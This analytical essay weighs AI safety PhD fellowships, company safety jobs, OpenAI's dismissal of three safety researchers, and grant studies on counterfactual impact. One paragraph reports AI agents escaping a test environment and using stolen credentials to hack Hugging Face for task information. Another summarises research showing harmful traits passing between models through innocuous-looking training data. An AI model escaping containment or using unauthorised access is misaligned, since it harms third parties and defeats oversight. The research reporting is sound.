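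According to crypto.news, Ronan Farrow reported in the New Yorker that OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams since 2024. This gives some support to FLI's doubts about how much influence safety staff have, since a company can close a team whenever it likes. It is also some evidence against the idea that safety teams help a company greatly in the race. If they did, OpenAI would have had a strong commercial reason to keep them. But a company may need a safety reputation most when it is young and trying to hire, and less once it has a billion-dollar product.

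In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. Supporters of safety work at companies could cite the incident as evidence that OpenAI needs more safety researchers, and FLI could cite it as evidence that such researchers can prevent little.

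Companies could do a lot to resolve this by publishing how they decide on releases. The most useful records would cover cases in which a safety team found a problem and the company then delayed, changed or cancelled a model, and cases in which the team objected and the company went ahead. Ten delays of several months would be hard to reconcile with FLI's view, and ten overruled objections with Leike's. It would also help to ask the engineers who make models more capable, in a survey, whether they would have joined without a credible safety team. If few say they would have stayed away, the argument about lending credibility is weak.

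### What company researchers publish

Safety researchers at AI companies publish a good deal. Anthropic names six projects from its fellows programme alone, including *TASTE*, which tests whether models can judge safety proposals. Anthropic's mentors supervise this research, though the fellows hold temporary placements.

One of the six, on subliminal learning, found that a trait can pass from one AI model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a preference, such as a liking for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any data with an obvious connection to the trait, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student came to like owls too, provided that both models had started as copies of the same original. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way. Companies often train models on other models' output, so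 a developer could check such data, find nothing wrong and still pass on a fault.

This finding is important, and the researchers published it even though it was awkward for the industry. They ran the main experiments on an OpenAI model that paying customers could train further, so a well-funded university group could have done the same. The result is good evidence that company-backed researchers can publish bad news, but weaker evidence that someone has to join a company to find it.

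Petri, another of the six, is a free tool that has one AI model play out many situations with a second model to see whether the second misbehaves. The fellows programme has also released software for tracing how a language model arrives at an answer. Academics can use both on models that are open to them. A company researcher can therefore help the independent critics FLI wants to protect, a benefit missing from the argument about losing critics.

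Published papers cannot show what a company held back. A list of the safety papers staff submitted for approval, with the number that managers blocked, delayed or edited, would be far more informative than another list of successes. No such figures are public for any of FLI's five companies.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The best recent evidence about dissent comes from OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The case became public on 1 October 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed them over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. On 8 October the three published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and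 Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council.

OpenAI said the next day that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't specify what information the researchers had shared or which rule they had broken.

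The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

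The three also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To find out, an outsider would need to see the policy, the messages to METR and the findings of the investigation. They would especially need to know whether other employees had shared similar material and kept their jobs. METR could also say whether it needed the information for its work.

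Even without those documents, we can still learn something from the case about the risks of dissent. Korbak says he lost his job over communication with investigators his employer had invited. A professor who criticised OpenAI would not have faced that risk, and a tenured one would have been very hard to dismiss. If OpenAI's account is right, dissent looks less risky, but safety staff still work under confidentiality rules that the company writes and interprets.

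The case also supports the other side in one respect, because Korbak and Balesni could do this work as insiders. Someone at a university could not have explained OpenAI's systems to METR or represented OpenAI in discussions with its competitors about monitoring. In late August, METR published a detailed report on the break-in, so at least some of what the company knew reached the public. The three researchers also published their objections under their own names within days of the first news report.

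One dispute at one company can't show how safe it is to dissent at the other four. An anonymous annual survey of safety staff would be better evidence, especially if it included a question about whether they had kept quiet about a concern and why. Comparing the answers at OpenAI from before and after October 2026 would directly test the chilling effect that the three described.

### How much access academics have

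A doctoral fellow has far less money for experiments than a researcher in a company's programme. The Cooperative AI Foundation's annual research budget would last two weeks at the rate Anthropic funds its fellows' computing.

| | Research money | Time it would last at $15,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | About $15,000 a month for computing | |
| Vitalik Buterin PhD fellowship | $10,000 for computing, travel and other costs | 20 days |
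| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027 | $7,000 a year for computing and conferences | 14 days |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, since many PhD students can also use their university's computers or an adviser's grant. But it may also understate the gap, because permanent company staff can have much larger budgets than Anthropic's temporary fellows. A survey of safety researchers at universities and companies would give a much better estimate, particularly if it recorded which experiments they had abandoned for lack of computing power.

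Access to models is a separate problem that money can't always solve. Anyone can pay to use a commercial model and study its behaviour, and a student can also examine the internal workings of an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters are free to download. But studying how a leading company's unreleased model develops during training requires the company's permission. crypto.news reports that the outside researchers in OpenAI's Safety Fellowship get about $15,000 a month in computing but no access to the company's internal systems. If the figure is right, those fellows have a computing budget on a company's scale but roughly the same access to models as academics.

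How much access to a company's models and private information matters depends on the research question. Collin Burns's probe for hidden knowledge and Lauro Langosco's experiment with an agent that ran past the coin did not require it, but testing whether a particular unreleased model is hiding its abilities requires access to that model. Researchers could estimate how much access matters by repeating a few important company findings with open-weight models. If most of the results held up, the case for joining a company would rest more on influencing its decisions and less on access.

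FLI could also weaken the argument for company jobs by helping outsiders get access to unreleased models. The three dismissed researchers wanted OpenAI to honour its promise about outside monitors, and METR's investigation shows that a company can let independent people examine a serious incident. But companies can withdraw this access unless a law requires it. Strong binding regulation, which FLI wants companies to support, could include that requirement.

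### A professor's students against a company researcher

Aditi Raghunathan and Zhijing Jin now train people who go on to do safety research. A researcher who joins a company may have better models to study but no PhD students, so a fair comparison has to include the people each researcher trains.

In this estimate, one experienced researcher working full-time on safety counts as one unit. A professor who spends half their time on research and supervises five students, each half as productive as an experienced researcher, would lead a group producing three units if all of its work were on safety (0.5 + 5 × 0.5). If half of its work were on safety, which may be closer to the truth for a group like Raghunathan's, the group would produce 1.5 units. If half of the students' safety research would have happened anyway under a different professor, the professor's contribution falls to about 0.9.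 To match the professor, the company researcher would need to be between 0.9 and 3 times as useful as an experienced academic, after subtracting what the next candidate for the company job would have achieved.

That range is wide enough for either side to be right. Someone who thinks access to unreleased models doubles the value of a researcher's work would choose the company over a university group that splits its time, but would choose a university group that works only on safety over the company. The calculation also leaves out what the students do later. Four of Chris Maddison's six former PhD students went to companies, though none of those companies is on FLI's list. FLI would have to count any students who later joined a company on its list as a loss, whereas Leike could count those who joined safety teams as a gain.

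Company researchers also train people. Anthropic has taken on more than 200 fellows since early 2025, compared with the 81 that the three doctoral funders had named over eight years. At four months each, Anthropic's fellows have had a combined total of about 67 years of mentoring and research, as much as 13 five-year PhDs. More than a third of its past fellows have joined Anthropic, which by FLI's standards makes the programme partly a recruitment channel for the race. By Anthropic's standards, those hires are evidence that the training worked.

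A better comparison would follow two groups with similar records at the time of their PhD, one that went to universities and one that went to company safety teams. After ten years, independent reviewers could judge the safety research that each group and its trainees had produced, and ask the trainees what they would have done without that supervisor. The earliest fellows could support a small version of this study by 2028. It would still be too early to study FLI's fellows this way, because the class most likely to have accepted the condition started only in 2026 and may hold its fellowships until 2031, in which case the two-year limit on joining a company would last until 2033.

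## How much the funding changed

A fellowship's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with the funding and what would have happened without it. The success of past fellows does not show how large that difference was, because the funders chose students who were likely to do well anyway. No public evaluation or survey appears to estimate this effect for the Open Philanthropy, FLI or Cooperative AI fellowships, so the best evidence comes from other awards.

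The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs the largest fellowship programme in the United States. *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program* (Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues, 2014) found that fellows took almost exactly as long to finish a PhD as applicants whom reviewers had rated just as highly but who received no money. Fellows did finish about nine months sooner than American doctoral students in the same fields (5.95 years on average, against 6.69), apparently because the NSF had picked fast students.

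Completion rates from an older evaluation, which Bartolone and colleagues summarise, support the same conclusion. Of the fellows reviewers had put in the top group, 72% to 75% finished a PhD, compared with 65% to 69% of those in the next group. Both groups had the same fellowship, so the money cannot explain the gap. Of the applicants in the lower group who did not receive the fellowship, 63% to 65% finished. The gap between the two groups of fellows was therefore larger than the gap between funded and unfunded applicants in the lower group.

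Selection probably matters even more for the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which accepted about one applicant in 38. The NSF was accepting about one in six at the time of the evaluation.

### Four possible effects

A fellowship might persuade someone to start a PhD instead of taking a job. *Supporting the Best and Brightest in Science and Engineering*, a study of the NSF fellowship, estimated that a 10% higher stipend attracts 8% to 10% more applications, and that higher stipends could draw some outstanding students away from other careers. But at most six of the 41 Open Phil fellows could have started a PhD because of the award, since the rest had already begun theirs. Even those six probably had other funding offers.

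Safety funders most wanted to influence students' choice of topic. A student might drop a thesis on robot navigation and take up alignment. The money might also keep a student in safety who would otherwise have had to work on an adviser's grant, but this effect would not be visible in a list of publications. Aditi Raghunathan worked on robustness before and after her award. Without it, she might have done the same research or spent three years on something else.

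Funding can also help students finish their PhDs. A student whose adviser runs out of money in the fourth year may leave without a degree, and an outside fellowship removes that risk. But an extra PhD does not always benefit safety, since the graduate may go on to make AI more capable, and a student who leaves early may join a safety organisation.

The last effect is on the community, and Catherine Olsson defended the Open Phil fellowship on these grounds. The benefits could reach people who received no money. If a fellow interests two labmates in alignment, the programme has changed three people's work. This makes the effect harder to measure, because one of those labmates may be a rejected applicant in the comparison group.

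### What the rules on existing funding imply

Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for applications, which Bergal posted to a mailing list for women in machine learning, welcomed students who already had funding. The money would make little difference to whether those students started or finished a PhD. Open Philanthropy could reasonably have accepted this if it mainly wanted to influence what people worked on and whom they met. In that case, the programme has to be judged on whether it changed those things, which is where the evidence is weakest.

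Among existing students, the Future of Life Institute wants those who lack funding specifically for existential safety research. A student with a secure assistantship in medical imaging could qualify, because the assistantship would not pay for research on existential safety. This rule should therefore affect existing students' research topics more than Open Philanthropy's did.

The rule is weaker for new students, who only need to plan to work on the subject. Many of them could have had a university stipend and an adviser who would let them work on it. FLI also has to rely heavily on what applicants say about their alternatives, and a student may not know what a future adviser would have paid for.

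One funder's effect can be small, as it was for the five students who won both awards. If Open Philanthropy had turned them down, FLI would presumably have paid for the whole fellowship, and the reverse is also likely, so each funder mostly saved the other money.

Similarly, when a fellowship replaces an adviser's grant, the adviser can spend the grant money on another student. University administrators told Bartolone and colleagues that NSF fellowships had this effect. Suppose a robotics professor has been paying a student who then wins a safety fellowship. The professor can now hire someone else, so the safety funder's award may in practice add one more robotics student. If the professor works on alignment, the extra student probably will too. A funder that wants to add alignment students should therefore consider who the adviser is, even when the fellow needs no help.

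In its first call, the Cooperative AI Foundation topped up existing stipends instead of replacing them, which gave universities less reason to withdraw their own support.

### How a funder could measure the effect

The short research programmes have not measured their effects well either. Thomas-Walters (2026) examined 17 of them, including MATS and Anthropic's, in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Christopher Clay, whose data on alumni careers appear in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, was looking for people to help him estimate the counterfactual effect, and Thomas-Walters knew of nobody who had estimated it.

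A commenter from MATS wrote that Open Philanthropy had done several detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact. Open Philanthropy may also have studied its own PhD fellows, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

Thomas-Walters proposed comparing people who narrowly won a place with people who narrowly missed one. This would work for the Open Phil fellowship if the funder kept its reviewers' scores. Researchers would take the lowest-scoring recipients and the highest-scoring rejected applicants from each year, then look up who now works on AI safety. Thomas-Walters suggested checking after 18 months, but a PhD takes longer, so six years would be better. The classes of 2018, 2019 and 2020 have already reached the six-year mark.

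The method works because reviewers cannot reliably rank applicants who are close in quality. In one set of ratings that Thomas-Walters cites, a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who turned out strongest had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". If the order near the cut-off is mostly luck, applicants just above and just below it should differ mainly in whether they got the money.

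The Open Phil fellowship is too small for a comparison with narrowly rejected applicants to reliably detect anything but a large effect. Suppose half of those applicants ended up in AI safety. Comparing all 41 fellows with 41 of them would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if about 80% of the fellows ended up in the field. To detect a rise from 50% to 60%, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group. Following 200 rejected applicants instead of 41 would help a little, but would bring in people further from the cut-off. Funders could get closer to the necessary sample size by pooling their data, as Thomas-Walters recommends for the short programmes.

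A researcher would also have to find out what the rejected applicants did next. Open Philanthropy considered later applicants for its other early-career scheme, so some people it rejected for the fellowship may have received its money anyway. Counting them as "unfunded" would make the fellowship look less effective than it was. The comparison would also have to include people who left research. *Early-career setback and future career impact* points out that failure may drive out less determined researchers, which would make those who remain after a rejection unusually persistent.

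Some commenters on Thomas-Walters's article objected that a near-miss study would leave out the best people. One who works at ML4Good, a training programme, expected the top three participants in a class of 15 to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. That seems right for someone like Noam Brown, who was already famous before his award. But a near-miss study would measure the effect on marginal applicants only, which is more useful for deciding whether to add five places than whether to run the programme at all.

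A survey of successful and rejected applicants could add information that public records lack, such as who else offered to fund them. The best time to ask is before the decision, when every applicant can say what they will do if rejected. Researchers could later compare the rejected applicants' predictions with what they did. MATS surveyed its alumni after the programme, and 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Both answers may be right, but they are guesses about what would have happened in other circumstances.

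To measure changes of topic, researchers could classify each fellow's papers from before and after the award. They would need to do the same for unsuccessful applicants, because interest in alignment was growing throughout machine learning. Suppose safety papers rose from 30% to 60% of the fellows' output and from 25% to 50% of the unsuccessful applicants'. Counting only the fellows would put the effect at 30 percentage points, but the unsuccessful applicants gained 25 points without the fellowship, which leaves an effect of five.

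### Evidence from the NSF fellowship

The NSF fellowship pays students for three years and leaves them free to choose their research. *Training across the academy* (Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino, 2021) followed 3,678 people who had won the fellowship or received an honourable mention between 1995 and 2005. An honourable mention brings public recognition but no money. The study matched winners with similar people who had received honourable mentions, using their field, year, sex, type of university and any earlier publications, and tracked their careers for ten years after the award.

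| Outcome | Estimated effect of winning |
|---|---|
| Finished the PhD | +2.5 percentage points |
| First job was a postdoc | +5.7 percentage points |
| First job was in academic research | +4.3 percentage points |
| First job was on the tenure track | None detected |
| Publications, adjusted for the number of authors | +11% of the average |
| Number of co-authors | About 19% more |

These are modest gains. If the Open Phil fellowship had the same effect on finishing, it would have produced one additional PhD among its 41 fellows. The true number could be lower, because students can win the NSF award before they start a PhD, while many Open Phil fellows had already completed the first years of theirs. But an honourable mention may also help a career, so the comparison may understate the value of winning.

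Graddy-Reed and colleagues found no increase in publications among the top 10% of publishers. This may not mean that elite students gain least, because the study identified the group by how much its members published over the whole period, including the years after the award. A student who reached the top 10% because of the fellowship would be compared with people who got there without it, which could hide a real effect.

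Bartolone and colleagues have the more useful evidence on research topics. They surveyed more than 10,000 fellows and people with honourable mentions, then estimated the fellowship's effects by comparing the two groups at the same reviewer rating and adjusting for differences in background. Fellows reported slightly more opportunity to choose their own projects. The effect was 0.10 standard deviations, so the average fellow reported more choice than 54% of the comparison group. Fellows were no more likely to change their field of study.

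This fits Ryan Carey's prediction that researchers would take the money and carry on as before, but it doesn't test the prediction directly, because a student who moved from poker to alignment would still be in computer science. The NSF also wasn't trying to move its fellows towards a particular subject, whereas Open Philanthropy chose people who said they cared about AI's long-term effects and invited them to retreats. One NSF fellow told Graddy-Reed and colleagues that there was no networking among the winners and that the experience "felt isolating". The NSF results are therefore very weak evidence about what a deliberately built community could do.

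However, fellows in the survey reported slightly less training and fewer opportunities to take part in research as part of that training, probably because fewer of them worked as research assistants. They were also less likely to apply for grants during the PhD. A safety fellow who wants independence from an adviser's agenda may also get less teaching from the adviser, although Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that winners were about four percentage points more likely to publish with their advisers.

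### Evidence from grants near the cut-off

The cleanest study of the value of winning a grant is *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018), which examined a €250,000 Dutch grant for recent PhD graduates. The Dutch research council ranked the applicants and funded everyone above a cut-off, so the researchers could compare the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

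About 26% of these winners later received a large mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the losers, and 28% became full professors, compared with 19%. After eight years, the winners had also received about €180,000 more in later funding than the losers. But publications, citations and the h-index, which combines the two, did not jump at the cut-off.

The gap arose partly because some losers stopped applying for grants. Only 40% of them applied for the mid-career award, compared with 59% of the winners. If the winners had applied at that 59% rate but succeeded only as often as the losers who applied, about 15% of them would have won the later grant. The rest of the gap comes from the higher success rate of winners who applied. Reviewers may have been impressed by the first award, or the winners may have had more time to write good proposals.

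*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* describes a similar pattern among British medical researchers. Those who won a grant brought in more research income afterwards, but overall there was no other difference in their academic output. Among women, however, winning increased how often other researchers cited their work.

The Dutch and British grants went to more experienced people than the AI fellowships did, so the exact figures should not apply to the fellowships. But AI safety has few large funders and they know one another's programmes, so an early award could easily make a later one more likely. This would help recipients continue their existing work, whether that is alignment or building better image generators, possibly as professors with many students. To advance safety research, a funder that chooses people regardless of topic therefore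 has to change what they work on as well as advance their careers.

### The cost of an additional safety researcher

Open Philanthropy committed about $8.7 million to its 41 fellows. The cost of each additional safety researcher depends on how many of the fellows would not be in the field without the money. The table's last column shows how many years the same sum would pay for an existing researcher at $150,000 a year.

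| Share for whom the money made the difference | Additional researchers | Cost of each | Years of salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | $4.2 million | 28 |
| 10% | 4 | $2.1 million | 14 |
| 25% | 10 | $850,000 | 6 |
| 50% | 20 or 21 | $425,000 | 3 |

If the figure was 50%, the fellowship was very good value for money, because a researcher may work on safety for decades. If it was 10%, the fellowship could still have been worthwhile, but Open Philanthropy would have had to compare it carefully with hiring people who were already trained.

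The near-miss study described above could not distinguish most of these rows from one another, or the first two from no effect. The careers of the first class favour the lower shares. Only three of its seven members now do any safety work, so the money made the difference for at most 43% of them, and those three had started safety work before they applied. If the award kept only one of them in the field, the cost of keeping that person was the full $1,245,000 that Open Philanthropy committed to the class. Later classes included more safety researchers, but many of them had also chosen the subject before they applied.

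The money freed for other students could lower the cost of each additional researcher. Suppose the fellowship changed nothing for 90% of the fellows because their professors would have paid them anyway. Those professors would have had up to $7.8 million to spend on someone else. If a tenth of that paid for extra students in AI safety, it would add nearly four people and reduce that cost from $2.1 million to about $1.1 million.

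Other considerations raise the cost. Thomas-Walters notes that a placement adds someone to the field only if an equally good person would not otherwise have filled the role. The same applies to PhD places, because a professor with room for one alignment student might otherwise have taken the next applicant.

The calculation also includes only the number of people, not how good they are. A fellow who would have worked on safety anyway might have done better research because the fellowship gave them more time and freedom, and one exceptional researcher could contribute more than several average ones. No study has measured these effects for the AI fellowships, and the NSF results suggest that the average gain in output is small.

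FLI's awards cost at least $210,000 each before tuition, about the same as Open Philanthropy's. If FLI's stricter rule on existing funding doubled the share of fellows whose careers changed because of the money, from 10% to 20%, it would halve the cost of each additional researcher. Smaller grants can be as cost-effective while changing a far smaller share of careers. If the Cooperative AI Foundation's $7,600 package for 2027 brought one recipient in 50 into AI safety, each additional researcher would cost about $380,000. The Open Philanthropy fellowship would cost more than that per additional researcher even if it changed the careers of half its fellows.
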